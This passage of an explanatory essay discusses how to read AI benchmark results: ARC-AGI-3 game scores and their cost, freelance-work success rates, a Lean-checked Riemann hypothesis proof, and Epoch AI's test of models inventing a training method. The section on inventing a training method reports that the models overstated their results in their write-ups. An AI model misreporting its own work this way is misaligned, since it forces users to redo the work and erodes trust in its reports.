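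The score doesn't account for the cost of computation. Astra's run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Most of that $13 pays for a person's time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

Actions and computation can also substitute for each other. A player who thinks through twenty possibilities before each move will need fewer moves than one who tries them out. Astra could do this without penalty, whereas each person had 20 to 30 minutes per game. Thinking longer to save actions is worthwhile where actions are expensive or dangerous, as in a laboratory experiment or surgery, but less so where someone needs many minor decisions quickly.

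The cost can be lower, though. On the games Astra solved with both the adapter and the Standard harness, it was about 3.7 times faster with the adapter and used 49% fewer tokens. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor with no internet connection. It used a compressed open-weight model that kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code, and did no training on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its designer built it for this competition, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's, but it shows that efficient play doesn't require tens of thousands of dollars.

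The score also omits everything a system learned before the first move, which Chollet's formula includes as priors. Astra had less experience of each game than a person did, so if people still learn more efficiently in his sense, the reason must be that Astra's training supplied more of the solution. Nobody has measured whether it did. Astra was trained on text about mazes, patrols and search algorithms, but the people in San Francisco were adults, and many had presumably played video games. The designers' ban on letters and symbols reduces the advantage of training on internet text but can't remove it, since a model could have learned from text and code how games tend to work.

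### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation. It didn't make a stronger claim, mainly because the games are so limited. They all have the same format and a small set of controls. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. Much of what people do lacks these properties. For example, a new manager of a failing shop can't simply undo a decision, gets different results from the same decision in different weeks, and has to decide what would count as success.

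ARC Prize had also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote after Astra's release that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. This is more careful than ARC Prize's claim when it published its human data: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Its evidence then was the gap between people and models on these games. That gap has since closed, which removes the evidence against AGI but does not prove that AGI has been achieved.

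Critics could reply that an organisation that builds a harder test whenever models pass the last one will never have to concede that AI has caught up with people. ARC Prize partly accepts this. It describes its aim as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, which it calls a moving target by definition. On this approach, AGI arrives when nobody can design a test that ordinary people pass and AI fails. This is reasonable as long as ordinary people can pass each new test. ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027, may not meet that condition. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, and many people seldom have ideas that are new to everyone.

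### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers some of what ARC-AGI-3's games leave out. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

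Success on these freelance projects is better evidence of breadth than any score on ARC-AGI-3, because the projects come from many lines of work and nobody designed them to suit a machine. But it is weaker evidence of learning, since freelancers mostly use established skills and a model's training data may include thousands of similar jobs. Success therefore doesn't show that the model could learn an unfamiliar trade.

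The index also shows that a near-perfect score on the games does not guarantee professional-quality work. GPT-6 Astra completed almost every level of ARC-AGI-3, but Anthropic's figures show it matching the professional on only about 21% of projects. Fable 5.2 did so twice as often, although the two models' adapter scores on the games differ by only about two points, so ARC-AGI-3 can no longer detect whatever separates them on paid work. A client who gave Fable 5.2 ten typical projects could expect about six results worse than a professional's, though some of those might still be usable.

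### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified the proof the next day and recorded this in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

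Nobody had a proof, so Claude can't have memorised one or closely paraphrased one from its training data, which makes this a very clean test of novelty. In April, the ARC-AGI-3 report had described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as far out of reach. The proof doesn't settle whether Claude adapts efficiently, but it is strong evidence that models can do more than repeat what people have already worked out.

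It is less clear how much of the achievement was Claude's alone. Alpöge has described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Credit for at least the early stages therefore belongs to both.

Mathematics also suits these models unusually well. The same ARC-AGI-3 report argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they have broad knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Mathematics has an enormous literature, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a system's mistakes on the way to a proof only use up time. The proof is therefore evidence of great depth in one field, but almost no evidence of how often such a model is right when no checker is available. Faisal reports that ARC Prize still sees a link between mathematics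 and its games, because both require exploration, planning, memory and finding useful goals.

### Inventing a training method

Models do less well at AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could invent a method for training other models. It compared their attempts with a method that human researchers had recently developed and that two of the models had not seen. Those two could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method gives, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

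This task resembles ARC-AGI-3 because both require a system to choose experiments, interpret them and revise its ideas. But a key press in a game has an immediate and certain effect, whereas a training experiment costs money and can give a misleading result by chance. A researcher also has to think of what to try instead of choosing from a short list of moves. The models' poor results suggest that skill at exploring small, predictable worlds doesn't carry over easily to this kind of work, although neither model was as good at the games as Astra later was.

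The models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which may matter more to a user than the failure. A user can plan around a system that gets 15% of the way and reports it accurately, but if the report is wrong, the user has to repeat enough of the work to find out. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, Buntz (2026) describes similar weaknesses in another study, which gave agents six days and $3,000 to do their own research. The agents reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments capably, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. Their papers received scores of "reject" and "strong reject".

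Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which came closer to the human result but didn't fully match it. Their training data already included the method, so their attempts don't test whether they could invent it. A fair test of a newer model needs a human discovery that is good enough to serve as a standard and too recent to be in the model's training data, and each discovery is usable for only a few months.
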